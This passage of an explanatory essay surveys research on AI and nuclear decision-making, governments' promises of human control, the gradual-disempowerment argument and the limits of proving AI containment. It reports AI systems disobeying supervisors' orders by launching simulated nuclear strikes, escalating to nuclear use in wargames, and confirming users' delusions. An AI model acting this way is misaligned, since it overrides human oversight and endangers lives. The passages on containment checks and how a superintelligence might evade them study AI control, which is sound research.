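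GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of all actions. Because the countries took so many actions, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation in a scenario that began without any conflict. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

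*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models in longer and more detailed crises. In each game, two models played opposing fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

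| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by giving each nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme. None of the models made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions. The opponent backed down in response to only 25% of nuclear threats.

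GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have considered it a cautious adviser.

Payne's rules help to explain the high rates. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that launched a nuclear strike may simply have been playing to win. In some scenarios, the model was also told that its opportunity might not come again. No real lives were at stake, and 21 games is a small sample for estimating any rate. Developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones, which might behave better or worse.

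### Why the results differ so much

A larger test in August 2026 had much less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about a military crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, recommended in between 8% and 22% of the answers, depending on the model.

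Part of the gap between 2% and 95% is a matter of counting. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns with two players. If each of those 32 decisions carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 48%

The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and from how two players can provoke each other, neither of which is part of a single-question test. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a low rate per answer is less reassuring than it looks.

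Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

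The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country on whether to destroy a rival that could not strike back. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. In a further experiment, with the question kept in English, it recommended launching 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most cases, whatever the language.

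Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in a real crisis, because launching always won the game at no risk and the instructions never mentioned civilians. The effect of language is more worrying than the rates, because a general would not expect a translation setting to change the advice.

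A model might also disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in simulated settings, in which models sometimes launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands.

These games cannot show that AI would be more reckless than a frightened president. Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne cautions that this record may be partly luck, because people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war. But the games do show that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, the language it reasons in, or chance, and that is enough reason not to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. Leaders could still use models for advice, and staff could put the same question to several models many times and show the leader how much the answers varied.

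### The case for an automatic response

Some strategists think keeping a person in the decision could itself be dangerous. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated response system for the United States. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time between detection and impact, and that a president might soon have too little time to decide. Their system would use AI to detect an attack and direct the response, following decisions leaders had made in advance. An enemy would have less reason to attack if it knew that the United States would retaliate even after the first missiles had killed the president.

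The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it was designed to presume the leaders dead and pass the authority to launch to a junior officer in a protected bunker, so even this system left the last step to a person.

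A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader could always back down. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable, because the machine would act regardless of the consequences. They tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. All three experiments gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that people would carry out, though the results were inconsistent. They do not recommend such systems, but they fear that governments will have a reason to build them anyway.

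An automated threat is believable because nobody can switch it off, but this also means nobody can stop it after a false alarm. If the leader could switch it off during a crisis, the enemy might expect this and ignore the threat. People who decide the response in advance also cannot account for situations they did not foresee, such as an attack of only five missiles.

The danger depends heavily on what triggers the system. The 1983 alarm would not have set off Dead Hand, because nothing had exploded. Requiring both a nuclear explosion and a dead communications line greatly reduces the chance of a mistake, though a nuclear accident and a power failure together might still meet both conditions. A system that fired on a warning alone would have no such protection. Yet Lowther and McGiffin's concern about the shrinking time to respond applies mainly to the warning stage, when the missiles are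 still in the air.

Countries can also deal with the lack of time without automating anything. Missile submarines are very hard to find, so a country that has them can absorb an attack, confirm that it was real and retaliate hours later. Governments can name successors or authorise commanders in advance to give the order if the leaders are dead. Delegating to people carries the risk that an officer might act without permission, but an officer can still notice that something is wrong.

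### What governments have promised

Zeng asked the Security Council in 2023 to ensure that humans always make the final decision on nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of such decisions. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel.

The best-known promise came on 16 November 2024, when China and the United States, then under President Joe Biden, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement with no inspections, penalties or definition of control. It covers only the decision, so either country could let AI handle everything that leads up to it. France and the United Kingdom have gone further, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Taken seriously,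 that would cover a program used to warn the president that an attack is under way.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. But such resolutions are not legally binding, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against this one.

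The United States was among those that voted no, a year after its statement with China. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected that the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime". This suggests that the United States was objecting to UN oversight rather than to human control, although a government's promise is worth less if it will not let others examine it.

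American law adds little protection. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2023 bill mentioned by Rivera and colleagues, would have required human oversight of nuclear launches, but Congress did not pass it. The annual defence act of December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The statement carries no penalty and does not limit the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

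Guterres told another Security Council debate on AI in September 2025 that humanity's fate could not be left to an algorithm and that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also called for a binding treaty, by 2026, to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

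The General Assembly had so far agreed only to talk about autonomous weapons, in informal consultations in New York in 2025 (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). A treaty would bind the countries that joined it, whereas none of the nuclear promises is binding. But a ban on weapons that attack without human control would not apply to software that only advises a president.

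### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

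Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. After returning, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

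Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement, because it covers all military decisions rather than only nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because "involved" requires less than "control". Dead Hand would satisfy it, since an officer in a bunker had to act before any launch. Taken literally, the agreement would require a person to take part every time an air-defence battery fires at an incoming missile, and neither country is likely to accept that delay. Without a text, nobody can say which decisions the two leaders meant, or whether they meant the same ones.

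Even a precise text would be hard to enforce. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a program wrote the president's list of options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is also no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

The less ambitious agreements of September may therefore do more good. A working communication line between the two armed forces could let one side explain an accident, or ask about an alarm, before the other responds. It would help only if messages reached the people monitoring the warning systems, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never did.

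## The argument that people could lose control gradually

Governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches because the stakes of that one decision are obvious. They have promised much less about who approves a loan, edits the news or drafts a budget. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of such ordinary decisions, without any AI seizing power. In the version they presented at a machine learning conference that summer, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argued that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states.

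The idea has since reached a wider public. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported that researchers thought the time to prepare was now, and that one called gradual loss of control "a civilization-scale problem".

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, sue or take their business elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people also have influence because institutions need them to function. A factory needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a television channel needs viewers. This gives people some power even where their votes count for nothing. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

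AI could remove institutions' need for people by doing the same work better or more cheaply. Autonomous weapons might carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse. An institution that no longer depended on people would keep pursuing whatever brought it success, such as profit or national power, and would have less reason to protect people's welfare.

Nobody has to want this result, because competition can produce it. Suppose that companies whose managers approve every important decision grow by 5% a year, while companies that let AI decide grow by 20%. If the AI-run companies start with 5% of the market, the ratio of their size to that of the others after *n* years is

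(5/95) × (1.20/1.05)^*n*

The two groups are the same size after 22 years, and after 44 years the AI-run companies have 95% of the market, although no manager has changed their mind. The growth rates are made up, and the result depends on human approval being a handicap. It probably would be in many industries, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to lower accuracy at tasks the AI does better than they do. A government could remove the handicap by imposing the same rule on every company, as laws against child labour did, but foreign companies might still undercut those that obeyed.

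### The economy

People influence the economy mainly by working and by spending what they earn. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall and a strike would no longer stop production. Companies would also make fewer things for people who had little to spend, and more for other companies and for AI systems. Shareholders would still own the companies, but they would have a reason to stop making decisions, because a fund that waited for its owners to approve each trade would earn less than one that didn't.

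Earlier machines did not have this effect. People who lost their jobs to tractors or looms eventually found other jobs, often better paid, that machines could not do. Kulveit's argument therefore holds only if AI can also do the new jobs, and for less money than even a person willing to accept very low pay. Even then, people might become richer in absolute terms while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Retired people with good pensions already live somewhat like this, though they depend on a society in which other people still work and vote.

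### Culture

Until recently, people wrote almost every story, news report and sermon, and an idea could spread only if other people repeated it. Ideas that ruined the people who held them therefore tended to spread less, though many harmful ones still spread. AI can now write material, recommend it and discuss it with readers. It can produce and test thousands of versions at little cost, and the versions that hold attention will spread, whether or not they do people any good.

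Suppose a town's newspaper closes because residents prefer a free AI news service tailored to their interests. Few care about council meetings, so the service rarely covers them, and no reporter is there to notice when the council gives a contract to the mayor's brother. Each resident has chosen the product they like better, but the town has lost a way to find out what its government is doing.

The cultural part of the argument is less convincing on its own than the economic part. AI can replace writers, but advertisers will still pay for human attention as long as people have money to spend. Whoever produces culture would have little reason to ignore people until those people had lost their incomes.

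### The state, and a government that lives on AI taxes

A government needs its people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. The figures below describe an imaginary country that replaces most of its workers with AI.

| Source of government revenue | Now | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | £80 billion | £20 billion |
| Taxes on ordinary companies | £20 billion | £20 billion |
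| Taxes on AI companies' profits | £0 | £160 billion |
| Share that comes from people | 80% | 10% |

At first this goes well, because the government has twice as much money and pays everyone a comfortable income. Then the largest AI company, which pays £60 billion a year in tax, asks for farmland and river water for its data centres, and local people object. Twenty years earlier, a month-long general strike could have cost the government up to 80% of that month's revenue. Now it would cost about 10% at most, while the company could reduce revenue by 30% by moving abroad.

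The country still holds elections, and a party that promised to refuse the company could win one. But voters live on payments partly funded by the company's taxes, so many of them vote to give it the land. The government has also replaced most of its tax inspectors, police analysts and soldiers with AI to save money, which leaves fewer people who could refuse an unlawful order. Each time a company wants something, people can still vote, but they have less power to refuse it.

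Oil-rich countries provide a partial test. Several Gulf monarchies live on oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, while in the imaginary country AI has replaced them in those roles too.

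When one part of society goes wrong, another part usually corrects it. Voters elect a government that restrains abusive employers, newspapers expose corrupt ministers, and businesses can refuse to invest under a reckless government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these corrections would fail together. To protect human jobs, a parliament would need voters who understood the problem and enough revenue to withstand a dispute with the AI companies, and by then it might have neither.

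### Why obedient AI would not be enough

In the imaginary country, every AI system might do exactly what its owner wanted. The company's AI works to increase profit, the finance ministry's AI protects revenue, and a voter's assistant correctly explains which party would pay that voter the most. Yet together these systems produce a country that few people would have chosen.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors and a former team leader at Anthropic, made this case in an August 2025 interview. According to Wilbin's summary, he thinks people could lose control of the future even if developers solve alignment, and he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By "doom" he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, a broader outcome than extinction.

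Some alignment researchers think this gives technical work too little credit. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion of the argument, one participant objected that gradual disempowerment is the sort of problem that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is meant to address. The objection is partly right, because alignment would make a solution easier to find. A trustworthy AI adviser could warn a finance minister where dependence on one company was leading, and could help governments negotiate and monitor an agreement to limit it. But alignment would not make anyone adopt the solution. The minister would still have to accept a smaller budget now, and other countries would have to sign the agreement while their citizens still had the power to make them.

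In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) goes further than Kulveit and imagines an AI that acts in the best interests of humanity as a whole. It makes so much better decisions than people that deciding for oneself comes to seem irrational. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for an adult who cannot manage their own affairs. People would have to choose between making worse decisions themselves and obeying the AI, and would gradually lose the skills needed to choose at all.

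Krook assumes that nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy. Many people would disagree, at least about parts of their lives. A patient who lets a surgeon make every decision about an operation does not feel enslaved. It matters more whether people could take the decisions back. They could not if nobody remembered how to run a hospital or a court, and this is the hardest part of Krook's argument to dismiss.

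### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment an existential catastrophe, a term that covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction. Their main conclusion would therefore be true even if everyone lived comfortably for ever, as long as people could never regain influence over their civilisation.

In this argument, people die out because they lose a competition for resources. An economy run by AI would need land, energy, water and raw materials, and its companies could outbid people whose work had lost its value. A government that did not depend on its citizens would have little reason to protect their property or feed them. People would first lose their influence, then their income, and finally the means to stay alive. In some of the sudden scenarios RAND studied, the last survivors would have to be hunted down, but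 that would be unnecessary here if the economy eventually took over all the land they lived on.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing influence to dying. In the example of the two groups of companies, those that kept human managers ended up with 5% of the market, but they had grown every year. A shrinking share would not make anyone starve unless the larger group also took something the smaller one could not do without, such as farmland, and the law stopped protecting the people who owned it.

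Keeping people alive would also take only a small share of a much larger economy. Feeding and housing 8.2 billion people at $1,000 a year each would cost $8.2 trillion, about 7% of what the world now produces. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same spending would be about 0.07%. A single government or rich owner who cared about people could pay for many of them. Owners whose AI systems obey them could also keep themselves and their families alive, and some would want to, so extinction requires even the owners to lose control. Kulveit's best reply is that owners who spend money on people would fall behind those who reinvest everything, and that a state run by AI might stop respecting ownership. Both could happen, but neither follows from the claim that people have lost most of their influence, so each needs its own argument.

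The low cost of supporting people would not protect them if nobody with resources cared about them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Horses survived because some people liked them. Unlike horses, people would begin the process with votes, property and lawyers that they could use to resist.

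### Whether people are handing over judgement now

The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers, along with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the researchers had one Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of risk. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the AI had written.

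| Kind of risk | What counts as severe | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. The percentages for actual harm correspond to about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million conversations. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never go back to tell it. The researchers calculated that on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

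Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest and sent them. Some later wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed kept believing them.

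Users also seemed to like these conversations. When they left ratings, they rated conversations with moderate or severe risk positively more often than average. Training models on users' ratings could therefore encourage such conversations as well as flattery. Moderate and severe risk also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kinds of users who left ratings may have changed.

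The percentages make the severity ratings look more certain than they are. The researchers report that the model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. One-level errors could greatly change the number of rare cases.

The study also measures something different from what Kulveit and colleagues predict. By its definitions, a programmer who lets Claude write all her code is not disempowered, because she has not distorted her beliefs or acted against her values. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that satellite navigation has led people to lose the skill of steering by the stars without making them less able to live as they wish. But if employers stopped needing programmers, programmers would lose economic power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. About 40%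 of the conversations in the study concerned software development, which may be its most important finding for their argument.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If teams in which the human merely approves the AI's work produce more, they could outcompete people who think for themselves. Important work would then reflect human values less, even though it still had a person's name on it. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that such teams could be common.

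### Governments that have delegated decisions

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's website, as a minister that would gradually take over decisions on public contracts. He said this would free the contracts from corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked, so a person remained answerable, but the government did not explain how people would oversee its decisions.

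Albania's reason for delegating complicates Kulveit's argument. Corrupt officials had been giving contracts to their friends, so human control was not serving the public well. A program that chose the best bid might serve it better. Yet whoever controlled the program would control all the contracts, and bidders would soon look for its weaknesses.

Other governments have delegated decisions to much simpler software. Australia's social security law lets computer programs make decisions and treats them as decisions by the official in charge. Under a scheme called Robodebt, the country's welfare agency compared people's benefit claims with their average income over a year and automatically demanded money from those who seemed to have received too much. The method was often wrong because many people's income varied from month to month. It was also unlawful, as the government conceded in court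 in 2019. In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

Robodebt shows that people can reverse a bad delegation, but only after years of harm. They succeeded because claimants could still find lawyers, journalists reported their stories and ministers feared losing votes. Kulveit and colleagues predict that these protections would weaken as AI spread, whereas in Australia software had taken over only the calculation of debts.

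### Whether people would resist

The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. He agrees that both scenarios improve on accounts that consider only the technology, but objects that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In both, feedback always makes matters worse, and nobody organises to reverse the slide.

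Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People's beliefs about AI can have effects of their own, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. Fear of losing work could create new parties and alliances long before AI had taken most jobs. Countries might adopt AI at different speeds, so some could learn from others' mistakes. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause before such AI exists.

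This is a good reason to doubt any smooth curve, including the one in which AI-run companies reach 95% of the market after 44 years. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, whose core argument is that AI would weaken people's ways of pushing back, such as votes, strikes and boycotts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve little. His objection is strongest for the early years, while most people still have jobs and governments still depend on their taxes, so the outcome may depend on whether people become alarmed before they lose the power to push back.

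Some of his mechanisms could also speed up the loss of control, such as attachment to AI and lock-in, where earlier choices make a system hard to abandon. Opposition might also turn violent, or frighten a government into using AI to control its own people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an online essay, points out that Kulveit's framework relies on institutions being healthy enough today to correct themselves, and questions whether a society that already struggles to agree on facts could recognise the problem at all.

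### Slow adoption and the work of supervising AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the use of extinction probabilities, offered a more hopeful view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and expect its effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life* outlines their view that a new method must first become a useful product, then people must choose to use it, and finally organisations must change their procedures, rules and laws to suit it. Within a year, a hospital might buy software that reads scans, but it might take ten more to change how it trains doctors and who is liable for a missed tumour.

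Slow adoption is compatible with the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it gives people more time to notice and respond. The main disagreement is about whether institutions will continue to need people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, for example by specifying tasks and monitoring the results. If they are right, people will keep much of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

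However, employers would have to find that supervision worth paying for. Where AI is clearly better than its reviewers, a company has a reason to cut them unless the law or an insurer requires them. A few essential supervisors might have great bargaining power, as air traffic controllers do, but this would not help people without such jobs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online response, notes that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, Apple's long-time chief executive. It asks what people would have left to do once machines had replaced human brains as well as muscles.

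Their recent writing puts more weight on how much will have to change. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He predicted that future jobs would be radically different, but that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace. They called institutions an important source of stability but said they needed serious reform, and wanted society's resilience to become central to managing the risks.

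Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that replacing workers is only one direction AI could take, and that researchers could do more to develop systems that make teams of people more capable. Their argument counters the view that full automation is inevitable. But they attribute the present bias towards automation partly to economic incentives, which also drive Kulveit's scenario. Research can create better alternatives, but companies will adopt them only if they are profitable or if governments require them.

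Adoption so far supports parts of both views. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users within about three years of its release, which is very fast for a new technology. But the number of users can't settle which view is right, because a person who asks for a recipe counts the same as an accountant who has handed over most of her work. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (leevinsel, 2026), a talk given in November 2026, maintained that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That may be true of private life, where people don't risk bankruptcy by adopting a technology slowly.

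The American army's use of Maven, the targeting system, fits both accounts. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, and it took years to change how units worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The 20 people who used it to match the work of more than 2,000 were supervising AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict people will. But Kulveit worries that an army that needs so few people also depends much less on its soldiers' consent.

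## Can control be proved in advance?

Handing a decision to AI would be much less risky if someone could prove beforehand that the system would do no harm. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligence will harm people. Other researchers think proofs are the only dependable way to control a superintelligence.

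### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number will not. The obvious way to test a more complicated program is to run it and wait, but if it is still running after a week, it might stop tomorrow or never. The halting problem is to write a program that can examine any program and its input and always correctly predict whether that program will stop on that input.

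Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker were always right. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the checker on the new program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction is "stops", the new program loops for ever, and if the prediction is "never stops", it stops at once. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program.

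### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues extended this result from stopping to harm. Take any program P, and build a second program that does two things in order:

1. It runs P, sealed off from the outside world so that P itself cannot hurt anyone.
2. If P finishes, it does something that harms people.

The second program does harm if and only if P halts. A checker that could always tell whether a program does harm could therefore tell whether P halts. No program can do that for every P, so no program can always tell whether a program does harm.

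To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Predicting whether it would do harm would then be as hard as predicting the same for every program. They concluded that no algorithm can solve the "containment problem", which they defined as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and letting it act otherwise.

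They were more cautious about what this means in practice, writing that people would at best have to accept some error rate, which could be very small but never zero. They pointed out that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in a missile launch, but people still use their phones. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

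### Proofs about one program

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. Suppose the only rule in an insulin pump's program is to order the dose the patient requests or 10 units, whichever is smaller. If the patient requests 10 units or less, the program orders that amount, and if the patient requests more, it orders 10. These two cases cover every possible request, including ones no tester would think of trying, which proves that the program never orders more than 10 units at a time.

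*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, made the same point by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, because engineers could build an AI that does not.

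That second objection has become harder to rely on since 2021. AI agents now write and run new programs all day, and much of their usefulness depends on this. But someone could still examine each program before it runs and block any they could not verify.

### A gatekeeper that refuses when in doubt

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this kind of gatekeeper. If a program breaks a rule such as "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can eventually confirm this by running the program in isolation. But no method can confirm the safety of every program that obeys the rule.

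One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program checks the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds an exception. The program is harmless only if the conjecture is true, which was still an open question when he wrote in November 2026. He ran it for a million steps and it did not open the safe, but that does not show that it never will.

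A cautious gatekeeper would refuse to run any program it could not prove safe. It might reject a harmless program, but nobody would get hurt. This does not contradict Alfonseca and colleagues, because their definition of containment also required letting every harmless program run. Without that requirement, a gatekeeper with sound proofs can keep out every program that breaks the rule. The Linux operating system already contains such a gatekeeper, called eBPF, which accepts an extension only if it can prove the extension is safe.

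The gatekeeper also rejects useful programs, and this may get worse as programs become more complex. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on all possible machines of a very simple type. The rule accepted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere in their design. It accepted 72% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47% of those with five. A better verifier would reject fewer safe programs, but a company that used one would still lose business to competitors that ran every program.

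Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% broke the safety rule, and among the programs he could classify, running each for 128 steps caught every violation. The theoretical difficulty hardly ever arises in ordinary programs, but it always arises in programs written to defeat their checker. The results are therefore reassuring about human programmers' honest mistakes, but less reassuring about a superintelligence that wanted to get past the checker, since it would have a reason to write such programs.

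### Time limits and filters

Every real computer has limited memory, and people can limit how long a program runs. If a program must stop after an hour, a checker can find out what it does by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in the worst case.

Many neural networks always finish running, because they perform a fixed number of calculations on each input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a checker could therefore, in theory, try every possible input. But an input of only 300 bits, enough for about 38 letters of text, has around 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

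Melo and colleagues suggested a filter instead. A second program checks each output and, if it fails, replaces it with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output passes the check, but somebody still has to write a check that detects harm.

Filtering outputs one at a time also does not prevent a harmful series of them. The pump never orders more than 10 units at a time, but a confused patient could request ten doses in an hour and receive 100 units. AI agents also act repeatedly, looking at the result of each action before taking the next. Melo and colleagues would require every agent to stop after a limited number of steps, so a checker could in principle examine the whole series.

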